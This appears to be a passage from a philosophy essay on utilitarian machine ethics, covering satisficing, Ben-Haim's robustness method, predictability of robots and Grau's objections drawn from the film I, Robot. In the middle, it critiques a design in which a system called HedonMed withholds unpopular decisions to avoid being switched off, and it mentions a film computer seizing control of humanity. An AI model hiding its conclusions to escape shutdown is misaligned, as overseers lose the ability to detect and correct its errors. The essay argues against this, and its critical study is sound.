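HedonMed satisfices differently. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, it finds *all* the acts that are good enough and treats any of them as right. By then it has already evaluated them. If it has calculated that one plan is worth 95 and another 82, choosing the second saves no computation, and a utilitarian would ask why the patient should lose 13 units.

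The paper's standard for "good enough" is also unstable. In one version, an act is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. But in one of the paper's examples, a doctor rightly gives Peter a medicine that will save his life and so leaves Paul in mild pain. Paul is less happy, so the act fails the test. Another version requires that no informed and reasonable person could reject the choice, which would need a separate account of what reasonable people reject. The paper ends by giving machines the duty to produce the greatest good, which is a maximising standard.

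Ben-Haim describes a way to satisfice that takes account of error. The decision-maker sets a required level and picks the option that could withstand the largest error and still reach that level. An option's robustness is its estimate minus the required level, divided by the typical size of its error, or zero if the estimate is below the level. Suppose one treatment has an estimate of 60 with a typical error of 8, and another has an estimate of 50 with a typical error of 1. If the patient needs at least 45, the first has a robustness of about 1.9 and the second has 5, so the second is safer. If the patient needs at least 55, only the first has any robustness. The method needs no prior distribution, but its choice depends on the required level, which somebody has to justify.

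### Predicting and checking the machine

People who live with a machine need to know roughly what it will do. Della Foresta counts predictability in favour of consequentialism, since the theory gives the same verdict whenever the facts are the same. But people can use that consistency to predict the machine's behaviour only if they know the facts and can do the calculation.

In Della Foresta's own example, two self-driving cars are side by side on a crowded motorway when a third car is about to hit the one carrying five passengers. They can be saved only if the other car, which carries one passenger, drives itself off the road, and he holds that the cars are obliged to arrange this. The lone passenger could have predicted it only by knowing how many people were in the next car and what the third car was about to do. A rule that a car never deliberately leaves the road would be much easier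 to understand, but in this case it would not save the five passengers.

A utilitarian can include the value of predictability in the calculation. Suppose a clinic's robot would break confidentiality for one patient in 1,000, and each breach would add 20 units of utility. Among 10,000 patients, the breaches would add 200 units. If 1 per cent of the patients heard about them and stayed away, losing 30 units each, the loss would be 3,000 units. The robot should therefore keep every secret, and its designer should publish the rule.

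This argument depends on people finding out. Sidgwick accepted that an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, and a machine that reasoned this way would be very hard to supervise. HedonMed comes close to reasoning this way. Since doctors would stop using a machine that shocked them, the paper gives HedonMed a decisive reason to withhold any decision so unpopular that everyone would agree to switch the machine off. Its designers would then see only acceptable recommendations, whatever the results of its calculations. They could not tell an error in its values from a sound but unfamiliar judgement, and they would lose the chance to correct the error.

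A better design would have the machine report the unpopular conclusion and let people decide whether to act on it. A utilitarian has good reason to prefer this, because a hidden error in one program would affect every robot that runs it. The drawback is that people will sometimes reject a correct recommendation. Stored rules also make robots easier to check, since an inspector can test whether a robot called an ambulance when the rule required it without repeating the month of calculation behind the rule.

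### When better calculation makes the objection stronger

Some objections to utilitarian machines would apply even if computation were unlimited. *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (Grau, 2010) discusses the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer takes control of humanity to save it from destroying itself. The film gives no reason to think that the computer's calculations are wrong, yet the audience is meant to side with the people who resist. Grau traces this reaction to the idea that a benefit to some people does not compensate another person who suffers for it without consent. His example is a doctor who kills one healthy, lonely patient and uses the organs to save five others.

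A utilitarian robot of limited ability would keep a rule against killing patients, because it could hardly ever be sure that an exception would do more good. But patients are protected in this way only as long as the robot calculates badly. In the case of restraint, suppose a better processor reduced false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In 100,000 cases, the robot would then restrain about ten people by mistake, losing 500 units but gaining 10,000 from the genuine exceptions. It would no longer have a utilitarian reason to keep the rule, but a patient who thought they had a right to leave would object as much as before.

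Grau makes a related point about the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and objected that if the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". A utilitarian may answer that the man need not think that way when he acts. Grau replies in a note that the problem is how the theory *justifies* this permission, so changing the decision procedure does not remove it.

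He thinks this worry matters less for robots, which need not have wives or projects of their own to set aside. But the people they act on do, so he would let utilitarian robots apply the theory to each other but not to us. Utilitarians can answer that refusing to harm one person also has victims, the five who die because they don't get organs. This dispute would remain even if robots could compute every expected utility exactly and instantly.
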